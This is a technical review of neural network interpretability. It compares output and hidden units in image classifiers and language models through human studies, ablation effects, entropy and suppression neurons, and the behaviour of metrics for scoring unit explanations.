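Gale and colleagues compared output and hidden units directly in AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they generated 100 images that activate it strongly. Five or six people then viewed each unit's images and said which object, animal or place the images had in common, if any. Conv5 is the last convolutional layer, and fc6 comes straight after it. The last column covers only units for which at least 80% of people said the images showed an object.

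| Layer | Units shown | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name agrees with the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

This very large gap is some of the best evidence that the units differ, because the procedure was the same for all three layers. However, part of the gap comes from the question people were asked. The instructions told them to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded only to stripes would have counted as a failure. The generated images also limited the output layer's score, since about 40% of output units failed to reach 80% agreement even though each has a known class.

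*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an online study of 767 hidden units in nine image models, including two vision transformers, without requiring names for the units. For each unit, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two further photographs activates it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study recorded more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed its quality checks.

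In most of the models, a layer's position hardly predicted how well people did. The exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned images, for which people found later layers clearly easier. The correlation between layer position and performance was much smaller for the same two designs trained on ImageNet alone. So the rise in class selectivity with depth doesn't necessarily make units easier to understand.

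The two studies are compatible because people can often see what a hidden unit's top photographs share without being able to name it as an object. This matters for benchmarks because a test on output units checks names, and Gale and colleagues found the biggest gap in people's ability to find a name.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two of the models by replacing the most activating test photograph with one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Participants' accuracy dropped sharply. They conclude that people understand only a small part of what hidden units do. But they didn't test output units, which might have shown a similar drop. An ImageNet class covers 0.1% of images, so even if an output unit detected sea lions perfectly, its 99th-percentile photograph would show something else.

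### How often units are active

A perfect output unit in an ImageNet classifier would be active on one image in a thousand. Hidden units have no such expected frequency, and their measured frequencies vary widely. Leavitt and Morcos found that most units in their ResNets were active on at least 80% of inputs, even when they trained the networks to be more class-selective. Sparse autoencoder features, by contrast, are active on very few inputs.

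The difference comes partly from how networks compute activations. Most hidden layers in these studies apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a hidden unit's activation can be exactly zero. Output layers don't apply ReLU, so an output unit has a positive or negative value on every image, and a researcher must choose a threshold for calling it active. If the threshold is the top 5% of activations for every unit, all units count as active equally often, and the difference disappears from the data. How often a unit is active also affects how reliable some evaluation metrics are.

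One unit in AlexNet's fc6 layer shows how a hidden unit can look like a class detector when it isn't one. Gale and colleagues ran about 720,000 correctly classified photographs through the network. Of the 60 that activated this unit most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. Its selectivity index was 0.92, meaning it was about 24 times as active on Monarchs as on other classes. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the unit did not activate at all on 72 of the others. It was active on about 17% of all photographs, which is roughly a hundred times the number that show Monarchs.

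By the definitions of Oikarinen and colleagues, "Monarch butterfly" has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.05 for this unit when only the top 60 photographs count as active. A lower threshold includes more of the butterflies but also many more other photographs. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other classes, over 99% of the active photographs showed something else. Other photographs outnumber Monarchs by about 580 to 1, so if one in fifty passes a threshold, those that pass outnumber the butterflies by more than ten to one.

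Gale and colleagues conclude from figures like these that the hidden layers of image classifiers don't contain object detectors. This is convincing for hidden units, but they report these figures only for hidden layers, so the figures can't show whether output units differ. The same odds of 580 to 1 apply to output units. The network classified all of these photographs correctly, so the Monarch output unit was more active than the other output units on each Monarch. But it may still have been more active on some moths than on some Monarchs.

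Hidden activations are also graded. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of each unit they studied form a single broad hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak for the most activating images. They take this as a sign that a unit behaves similarly at high and moderately high activations. Neuron 136 is a reason for caution, because the images that activate it change from skiing to dogs as activation falls, and two overlapping groups of images can easily produce one smooth hump.

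These differences in frequency may be smaller in language models. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, but a few tokens make up much of any text and most tokens are rare. The output units of a language model should therefore vary widely in how often they are active, so a benchmark built on them could cover a wider range of frequencies than one built on ImageNet.

### The layer next to the output

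Hidden units are most like output units in the penultimate layer, and researchers have a fairly good account of why. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets. They kept training after the networks made almost no errors on the training images, and measured what they call last-layer activations, which are the inputs to the output units and so come from the penultimate layer.

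A pattern called neural collapse appeared as training continued. The activations for images of the same class became nearly identical. The average activations of the classes, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approached −1/(C − 1), so with 1,000 classes each angle would be almost a right angle. The weights of each output unit also lined up with the average activations of its class.

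Collapse makes activations across the penultimate layer depend strongly on class. In a completely collapsed network, each penultimate unit would have one activation level per class, and nothing else about a training image would affect it. But a unit need not prefer a single class. Rotating all the class means together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so collapse doesn't require any class to line up with any unit.

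ReLU restricts the possible rotations because activations can't be negative. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, suggest that this may leave many units silent for whole classes. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each on four sets of small images. By the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were silent on every training image of a given class. Most of these units were active for other classes. On CIFAR-100, 4,095 of the 4,096 units were silent for some classes and active for others.

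Penultimate units are still far less class-specific than output units. On CIFAR-100, 56% of units were silent for a given class, so the average unit was active on at least one image from about 44 of the 100 classes, while an output unit is meant for only one. The networks were simple, with no convolutions and a squared-error loss, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a ResNet or a transformer. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that collapse weakens with distance from the output.

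The CLIP-Dissect paper provides the strongest evidence that some hidden units resemble output units. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the layer4 units of ResNet-50 and compared each label with the class names. They also checked whether layer4 and output units with similar concepts had large weights between them. In their examples, the layer4 units with the largest weights to a class seemed to detect something close to that class. They conclude that single units in this layer already represent some classes quite completely.

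Neural collapse may explain this. In a collapsed network, the weight from a hidden unit to a class's output unit is proportional to how much more active the hidden unit is on that class than on average. A hidden unit with a large weight to a class therefore responds to that class, and a method that describes what activates the unit will tend to return something like the class name. This holds only to the extent that the network has collapsed.

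However, the correlation between weight and similarity was only r = 0.120 over all 2 million weights and 0.258 over the 50,000 largest. Squaring these shows that weight accounts for 1.4% and 6.7% of the variation in similarity. Errors in CLIP-Dissect's labels probably lower both figures, so the true relationship may be stronger. Even so, the typical layer4 unit isn't a near-copy of an output unit. In the CLIP-Dissect paper's class-prediction experiment, the label of the layer4 unit that contributed most gave the right class for 10.28% of images, which is about a hundred times better than chance, but for most images it pointed to some other class.

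The result can't extend to earlier layers in the same form because their units have no direct weights to the classes. A layer2 unit that responds to stripes, for example, affects the output only through later layers, which may combine its response with others to recognise zebras, tigers or deckchairs. Other measurements suggest that only hidden units near the output resemble output units. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity stayed high only in the last block. Leavitt and Morcos found that their penalty barely changed the highest selectivity available from combinations of units in the final two convolutional layers, but reduced it in other layers.

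The human study by Gale and colleagues did not test AlexNet's penultimate layer, fc7, so its figures of 3% to 4% describe units at least two layers from the output. Penultimate units might have scored higher. If so, a benchmark that takes hidden units only from layer4 will make hidden units look more like output units than most are.

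## How output and hidden units differ in what they do to the model's answer

A description of what activates a unit does not specify how the unit affects the model's answer. For an output unit of a classifier, the two are nearly the same. The "sea lion" unit is active on sea lions, and its activity makes "sea lion" the answer. A hidden unit can respond to one thing and push the answer towards another, or even away from the thing it responds to. A test on output units therefore can't reveal when an explanation correctly describes what activates a unit but is wrong about its effect.

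### Two functions of the same unit

Oikarinen and colleagues separate the two questions by cutting the network at the layer that contains the unit. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on input x, b(x) for the activations of the other units in its layer, and g for all the later layers. The network's answer is then

f(x) = g(a(x), b(x))

An input-based explanation approximates the function from x to a(x). An output-based explanation approximates the function

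z → g(z, b(x))

which gives the answer that would result if someone set the unit to the value z and left the rest of its layer alone. Oikarinen and colleagues think an ideal explanation would describe both functions, possibly with a separate text for each.

The second function depends on x as well as z, because the other units still respond to the input. The same change to a unit may therefore alter the answer on one input but not another. Some units, such as a linear probe, have no second function. The probe's value is computed from the network's activations, but the network doesn't use it, so changing it has no effect on the answer.

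An output unit feeds only into the softmax, so raising the activation for class c by d multiplies the probability of c relative to every other class by exp(d) and leaves the ratios among the other classes unchanged. This holds for every output unit on every input. A method that finds the class name from the activating images therefore also describes the unit's effect correctly, without having examined it. In a language model, researchers also know an output unit's effect before running any test. The token's name describes that effect but may describe the inputs badly, as with the "York" unit, which is active after "New".

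The effect of a penultimate unit in an image classifier is also easy to compute. Raising unit j by 1 adds its weight w_cj to the activation for class c. In ResNet-50, the unit affects the output units only through a list of 1,000 weights, some positive and some negative. The weak correlation between these weights and CLIP-Dissect's labels, described earlier, suggests that a short label based on activating images is a rough guide to the list at best. Units in earlier layers have no such list, so researchers have to measure their effects by experiment.

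### How much of the effect comes from the top activations

Researchers usually measure a unit's effect by ablation, replacing its activation with zero or its average value and recording how the answer changes. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and ran the network on ImageNet's validation images. For each image, they expressed the changes in accuracy and loss as fractions of the network's totals and averaged the two. They then sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the absolute changes, starting with the highest activations. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect.

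| Most activating images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, layer4 | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN describes a unit from its top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect from its top 100. CLIP-Dissect's label for a layer4 unit is therefore based on images that account for about 2% of the unit's effect. Each of these images contributes about ten times as much as an average one, but there are very few of them. Leaving out the other images does little harm if they show weaker examples of the same concept, but a lot for a unit like neuron 136, which responds most strongly to skiing and less strongly to dogs.

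The figures may overstate how widely the effect is spread. Absolute changes never cancel out, so thousands of tiny, unsystematic changes can add up to a large share of the total.

Oikarinen and Weng did not ablate output units, but we can estimate from the softmax what they would have found. If the network gives "sea lion" a probability of 0.001 on a photograph of a teapot, removing the sea lion unit would raise the other probabilities by only about 0.1% of their value. The unit therefore matters mainly on the 50 photographs of sea lions and the few others to which the network gives a sizeable sea lion probability. Most of these should be among the unit's top few hundred images. A method that uses only the top images therefore probably captures much of what an output unit does. It captures very little of what a hidden unit does, and a test on output units would not reveal this.

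### Testing the same explanations on inputs and on effects

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations of a language model's neurons in both ways. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

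For the test on inputs, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing examples of the concept, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was inactive in a sentence about Thursday and active in one about Philadelphia. GPT-4's scores did not reflect such errors, partly because each score used only ten text samples, five of them from the neuron's top activations.

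The researchers tested neurons' effects by copying activations from one run of the model to another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They copied a neuron's activation into this run from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They therefore tested groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, which cover 27% of all the explanations. On most tasks, these groups changed the answer about as often as random groups, though the number neurons did better than random ones.

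Huang and colleagues also chose neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test prompts, and these had larger effects than the neurons chosen by explanation. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. Neurons that responded to a concept often helped to carry it, so the explanations probably failed partly because they were wrong about which inputs activate the neurons. Raising a single output unit far enough always changes the answer to its token, whereas the hidden groups that worked contained hundreds of neurons.

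Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, provide cleaner evidence because they compared descriptions written from inputs with descriptions written from effects. They studied individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Some of the features came from the MLP layers, which are the layers of a transformer that contain its neurons. Others came from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. A language model wrote the descriptions from three kinds of material:

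- MaxAct, the common approach, uses the text that activates the unit most.
- VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the weights of the output units, to find the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most.
- TokenChange sets the unit to a high value on random prompts and records which tokens' activations change most.

To test a description on inputs, the researchers had another model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. To test it on effects, they held the unit at high values while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, a task where guessing would succeed a third of the time.

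| Units | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | Inputs | 85.6% | 71.2% | 74.0% | 86.2% |
| | Effects | 36.9% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP features | Inputs | 50.4% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 55.7% |
| | Effects | 35.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2 2B, residual features | Inputs | 56.6% | 50.1% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
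| | Effects | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual features | Inputs | 30.3% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| | Effects | 71.8% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 71.2% |

For the Llama neurons, MaxAct descriptions passed the test on inputs 85.6% of the time but did barely better than guessing on effects. This kind of failure can't occur with output units, and it doesn't occur with every hidden unit. On the residual features of Llama-3.1, MaxAct described effects as well as TokenChange did and better than VocabProj. The low scores for neurons can't be due to MaxAct alone, since descriptions written from the effects reached only 46%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP units are harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, and they describe the test on effects as fairly noisy.

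One of their features is active on text about business and financial competition, and it promotes the idea of war. The two descriptions fit together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a reader couldn't guess either one from the other. The researchers also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 features of Gemma-2. The two were similar for 41%, described different aspects that made sense together for 23%, differed in how general they were for another 23%, and had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. All the descriptions had passed both tests, so the sample leaves out features for which MaxAct got the effect wrong.

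*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes this comparison by scoring each sparse autoencoder feature on the share of its most activating tokens that it also promotes. The "war" feature would score low. A smaller check, in the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, found problems in 19 of 50 feature explanations. In 7 of the 19, the feature seemed easier to understand by its effect on the output, but the explanation did not mention this.

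A higher score on inputs may go with a lower score on effects, which would be worse than the two being unrelated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and colleagues that found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on intervention.

### Indirect routes and self-repair

Ablation can also make a hidden unit look less important than it is. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a 12-layer CLIP image encoder. Its neurons have almost no direct effect on the output and act mainly through later attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the image. The researchers use the term "second-order effect" for the contribution that passes through these heads and then directly to the output.

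Gandelsman and colleagues removed the influence of all the neurons in layer 9 in two ways and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, and 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order effects with their averages. They attribute the greater damage from the smaller intervention to self-repair. When the activations themselves change, later layers respond and partly compensate, but they can't compensate when a contribution is removed from the final output. Output units have no later layers, so ablating them avoids this problem.

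At each position in the image, a neuron's second-order effect is its activation multiplied by later heads' attention to that position and by a fixed vector. A strongly active neuron can therefore have little effect if the heads attend elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) similarly notes that in image classifiers, including ResNet-50, a feature that helps to identify an object may also appear elsewhere in the image, where it activates hidden units but is unrelated to the object.

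Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images. In Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 results, the top 2% of images accounted for only about 10% of a channel's effect. Both results can be true, even apart from the difference between the models, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by activation and counted every route to the output, while Gandelsman and colleagues ranked them by the size of the effect and counted one route.

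The second-order effects also gave useful descriptions. Many neurons were polysemantic in their effects, and one pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". The researchers used such overlaps to design pictures to mislead CLIP. Of 100 generated pictures of dogs, an average of 22.7 fooled CLIP into choosing "deer" over "dog", compared with 6.3 using descriptions based on ordinary ablation and 0.3 using random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the success rate was only 5% to 8%, but still higher than with any alternative. The descriptions predicted mistakes the model went on to make, which is a stronger test than agreement with a class name.

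### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

In image classifiers, the hidden units nearest the output are the most similar to output units. The last neurons of a language model are just as close to the output, but many of them do things that no output unit does. These last neurons add to the residual stream, which is rescaled by a step called LayerNorm before it reaches the output units. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the output units' weights gives an estimate of how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score.

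Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues made this estimate for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). Prediction neurons raise a related set of tokens, such as years, and leave most others alone. Suppression neurons lower a related set. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, but at the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. Five models from the Pythia family showed much the same pattern.

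The suppression neurons clearly show that what activates a neuron can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the probability of years is thus active just before "1970". The explanation "places where a year comes next" would describe its inputs correctly, but a reader who concluded that the neuron helps to predict years would have the effect backwards. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. They think the model combines many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, into a more reliable estimate of whether a year comes next. An output unit can't suppress its own token, because raising its activation always makes that token more likely.

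Gurnee and colleagues also looked for universal neurons, which are active on the same inputs in all five copies. Only 1% to 5% of neurons in the models they tested met their threshold, and almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that ablating universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than ablating other neurons. The neurons in a hidden layer therefore differ greatly in how much they affect the model's predictions, and a benchmark that averages over all of them mostly measures how well a method describes neurons that have little effect.

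### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layers affect all tokens almost equally. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium whose weights were among the largest in the model but whose estimated effect on the tokens was the most uniform of all. They called it an entropy neuron, after entropy, the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

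An entropy neuron acts through LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The neuron adds a large amount in a direction that has little direct effect on the output units. This raises the standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks the rest of the residual stream. Suppose the output units for three tokens have activations of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives the tokens probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron halves the activations, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

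Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, once letting the LayerNorm scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the replacement's effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions in it that have almost no influence on any output unit. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

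One of these neurons becomes more active when a passage repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row and, during the repeat, limited the neuron's activation to its earlier average. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. "Repeated text" is a fair input-based explanation of the neuron, but it leaves out the neuron's effect, which is to make the predictions less certain. VocabProj would probably miss that effect too, since it describes a unit by the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Tests on class or token names don't include any unit whose correct description is "less certain".

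Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the predictions towards or away from how often each token occurs in text overall. One such neuron in a Pythia model lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, this moves its predictions closer to the overall frequencies, the opposite of what one would expect from the neuron's weights.

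Later work supports the account of entropy neurons but limits what they explain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to serve as assistants. The two often differ in confidence, but they largely shared the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. However, similar weights show only that the neurons would have similar effects if equally active. The further training could have changed how often they are active.

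*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm. Ablating the top three confidence neurons changed the loss substantially in the original GPT-2 medium, less but still noticeably in a version that had extra training and kept LayerNorm, and hardly at all in the version without LayerNorm. These neurons' effect on the answer therefore depends on a step that comes after them, and no description of their inputs could have predicted that removing that step would nearly eliminate their effect.

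## Whether evaluation metrics are ranked alike on different units

A bad metric can give a wrong explanation a high score, so metrics need testing too. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics in two experiments. In the first, they damaged correct explanations of both output and hidden units and checked whether each metric's score fell. In the second, they checked whether each metric gave correct explanations higher scores than incorrect ones. This requires units whose function is known, so they did not use ordinary hidden units. The main results of the first experiment follow from the metrics' formulas and should hold in any layer. The ranking from the second depends much more on which units and labels the researchers chose.

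### Damaging correct labels

The first experiment starts from the concept vector of a unit's correct explanation, which has a 1 for each input that contains the concept and a 0 for the rest. The missing labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled. This imitates an explanation that is too general, such as "animals" for a unit that is active only on dogs.

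A good metric should give the damaged explanation a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all metrics to between 0 and 1 and measured the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share is above 90% in both tests.

Errors in real explanations aren't random, so they also tried real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. On the output units of a vision transformer, no metric crossed the 90% threshold, but some percentages changed a lot. In the extra labels test, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive inputs) rose from 0% with random labels to 64.5% with real superclasses. Even the smallest superclass is probably often much more than twice the size of the class, which would make the mistake easier to detect.

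The missing labels test is especially relevant to polysemantic units, because a metric that fails it may not penalise an explanation that names only one of a unit's concepts, such as "skiing" for neuron 136. Output units seldom respond to several concepts, so a benchmark built only on them understates how serious the failure is.

### The result for an ideal unit

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the inputs that contain its concept. Let A be the share of all inputs on which the unit is active, C the share labelled with the concept, and B the share that are both. At first, all three equal the same value, g, and recall, precision, IoU, F1 and accuracy all equal 1.

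Extra labels double C to 2g and leave A and B alone. The scores become:

- Recall = B / A = g / g = 1
- Precision = B / C = g / 2g = 1/2
- IoU = B / (A + C − B) = g / 2g = 1/2
- F1 = 2B / (A + C) = 2g / 3g = 2/3
- Accuracy = 1 − g, because the unit and the explanation now disagree on a share g of the inputs

Missing labels halve both B and C. The table gives the results of both tests. Mean activation difference is a unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. Oikarinen and colleagues derive the results for the first six metrics, and those for the last two follow from the definitions in the same way.

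| Metric | Score after missing labels | Score after extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1/2 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1/2 |
| IoU | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Accuracy | 1 − g/2 | 1 − g |
| Balanced accuracy | 3/4 | 1 − g/(2 − 2g) |
| Mean activation difference | 1 − g/(2 − g) | 1/2 |
| Pearson correlation, for small g | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 in each class. If someone wrongly adds a class's label to 50 images from other classes, half of the images with that label are wrong and IoU drops to 0.5, but accuracy only drops to 0.999. Accuracy stays high because nearly all the images neither activate the unit nor have the label, and these count as correct.

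For a concept this rare, the loss of accuracy equals the 0.001 that the test requires. In simulations with g = 0.001, accuracy therefore passed the threshold in 48.4% of runs, and with g = 0.0001 it never did. The choice of threshold also mattered on real output units. Accuracy fell by more than 0.0001 for 99.9% of them, by more than 0.001 for 61.5% and by more than 0.01 for 6.3%. For F1, the share of units stayed between 98.7% and 99.8% across these thresholds.

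Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a stricter definition that avoids the arbitrary threshold. A metric passes if its score on an ideal unit always falls by at least some fixed amount, however rare the concept is. Accuracy fails because the drop in its score shrinks to zero along with g, while F1 passes because its score always falls by a third. This argument doesn't depend on which layer a unit is in, so accuracy is a poor metric for rare concepts in hidden units as well as output units.

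When a unit is active on at least a tenth of inputs, most of the metrics that fail the extra labels test do detect the extra labels, with recall the main exception. Balanced accuracy could therefore be safe for scoring a hidden unit that responds to a common concept such as blue. But researchers usually don't know in advance how common a unit's concept is.

### How sampling hides extra labels

A good metric can fail if researchers compute it on poorly chosen inputs. To save money, many studies of language models score an explanation on only a few of the unit's most activating inputs and a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% by activation and 25 random inputs. Correlation passes both tests on the full dataset but fails the extra labels test on this sample.

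This happens because extra labels usually fall outside the sample. For an ideal unit, the chance that at least one extra label lands on the 25 random inputs is 1 − (1 − g)^25, which is 22% for g = 0.01 and 2.5% for g = 0.001. These figures are close to the 22.6% and 2.7% of simulations in which the score fell. Oversampling the top activations makes correlation behave like recall.

This helps explain why GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons could score so well despite the high error rates found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes language model features with structured patterns, still uses 50 activating and 50 random examples by default. If a description wrongly covers an extra 0.1% of text, 50 random examples have about a 5% chance of revealing the mistake.

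### From the ideal unit to any unit

Real units never match their concepts perfectly, and hidden units match them less well than output units do. For correlation, this makes no difference to the tests. Let r be the correlation between a unit and its correct explanation, and let g now be the share of inputs that contain the concept. In a large dataset, the correlation after the two kinds of damage is approximately

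missing labels: r × √((1 − g) / (2 − g))

extra labels: r × √((1 − 2g) / (2 − 2g))

Neither square root can exceed 0.71, so correlation loses at least 29% of its value whatever the unit's activations look like. Missing labels, for instance, halve the covariance between the two vectors, but for a rare concept they reduce the concept vector's standard deviation by only about 29%. The tests can go wrong only if r is already close to zero, or if there are so few labels that chance plays a large part.

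F1 and IoU are less secure. Missing labels always lower F1 on average, but the analysis by Oikarinen and colleagues implies that extra labels lower it only if F1 is greater than twice the share of unlabelled inputs on which the unit is active. If only the top 5% of activations count as active, that share is at most about 5%, so extra labels lower any F1 above roughly 0.1.

The result changes if any activation above zero counts as active. Most units in Leavitt and Morcos's ResNets are then active on at least 80% of inputs, and for a rare concept, twice that share is about 1.6 or more. F1 is never above 1, so adding random labels would raise it. F1 is therefore suitable for hidden units only with a strict activation threshold.

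### Output units and layer4 units compared

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units in eight settings. Four settings use output units, from two image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2. Two use bird attributes, one with concept bottleneck neurons and one with linear probes. The other two use layer4 units, the only ordinary hidden units in the experiment. The table shows the percentage of units for which each score fell, first for missing labels and then for extra labels. The ResNet-18 was trained on Places365 and the other two networks on ImageNet.

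| Metric | Vision transformer, output | ResNet-50, layer4 | ResNet-18, output | ResNet-18, layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.92 / 99.92 | 100 / 100 | 99.14 / 99.42 | 100 / 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 100 / 99.85 | 100 / 97.84 | 99.42 / 99.42 | 100 / 99.79 |
| F1 | 95.64 / 99.70 | 100 / 100 | 56.77 / 98.85 | 99.79 / 100 |
| WPMI | 95.94 / 99.70 | 86.64 / 100 | 95.68 / 0 | 91.17 / 100 |
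| Balanced accuracy | 95.86 / 23.98 | 100 / 21.12 | 95.68 / 99.42 | 100 / 65.71 |
| Accuracy | 0 / 63.08 | 0 / 71.07 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Precision | 46.09 / 99.62 | 47.33 / 100 | 48.13 / 98.85 | 45.38 / 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 49.47 / 99.70 | 46.30 / 100 | 46.97 / 99.71 | 45.38 / 100 |
| Recall | 95.94 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 95.68 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Agreement is greatest where the algebra leads us to expect it. In all eight settings, correlation fell for at least 97% of units in both tests. Recall never fell when labels were added. Precision fell for slightly under half the units when labels were missing, because its expected value doesn't change and chance moves it up about as often as down.

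Some other results differ sharply between output and hidden units. The two ResNet-18 columns give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same network. F1 fails the missing labels test on the output units, with 56.77%, and passes on layer4, with 99.79%. WPMI, which scores a word higher if it fits the active images and lower if it is common, goes from 0% on the output units to 100% on layer4 in the extra labels test. Balanced accuracy goes from a pass on the output units to a fail on layer4.

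The researchers chose the metrics' settings differently for output and hidden units, which could account for some or all of this difference. For output units, they used whatever setting worked best on a random 5% of the units, only about 18 of the 365 in the ResNet-18. For the hidden units in layer4, they always counted the top 0.5% of activations as active.

The threshold probably explains the F1 result. If it is so strict that only a few images count as active, A is tiny and F1 is almost exactly 2B / C, or twice the precision. Missing labels then raise or lower F1 at random, much as they do precision, and 56.77% is close to the 50% expected by chance.

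For WPMI, doubling the number of labels lowers the score by λ log 2 for each active input, where λ is the strength of the penalty, so the score doesn't change if λ is zero. A result of 0% suggests that tuning had set λ at or near zero. In the vision transformer, WPMI fell for none of the 1,000 ordinary output units, but for 99.70% of units when the researchers included 400 extra units for broader categories. Both results come from the same layer of the same network, so a difference between output and hidden units can't explain the change. Oikarinen and colleagues also attribute WPMI's mixed record to its settings.

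The bird attributes support the explanation based on frequency. Each attribute appears in at least 5% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% for an ImageNet class, and many more metrics passed, including balanced accuracy, which passed every test. Accuracy never fell with missing labels in the four settings in the table, but with the bird attributes it fell for 86.92% of bottleneck neurons and 100% of linear probes.

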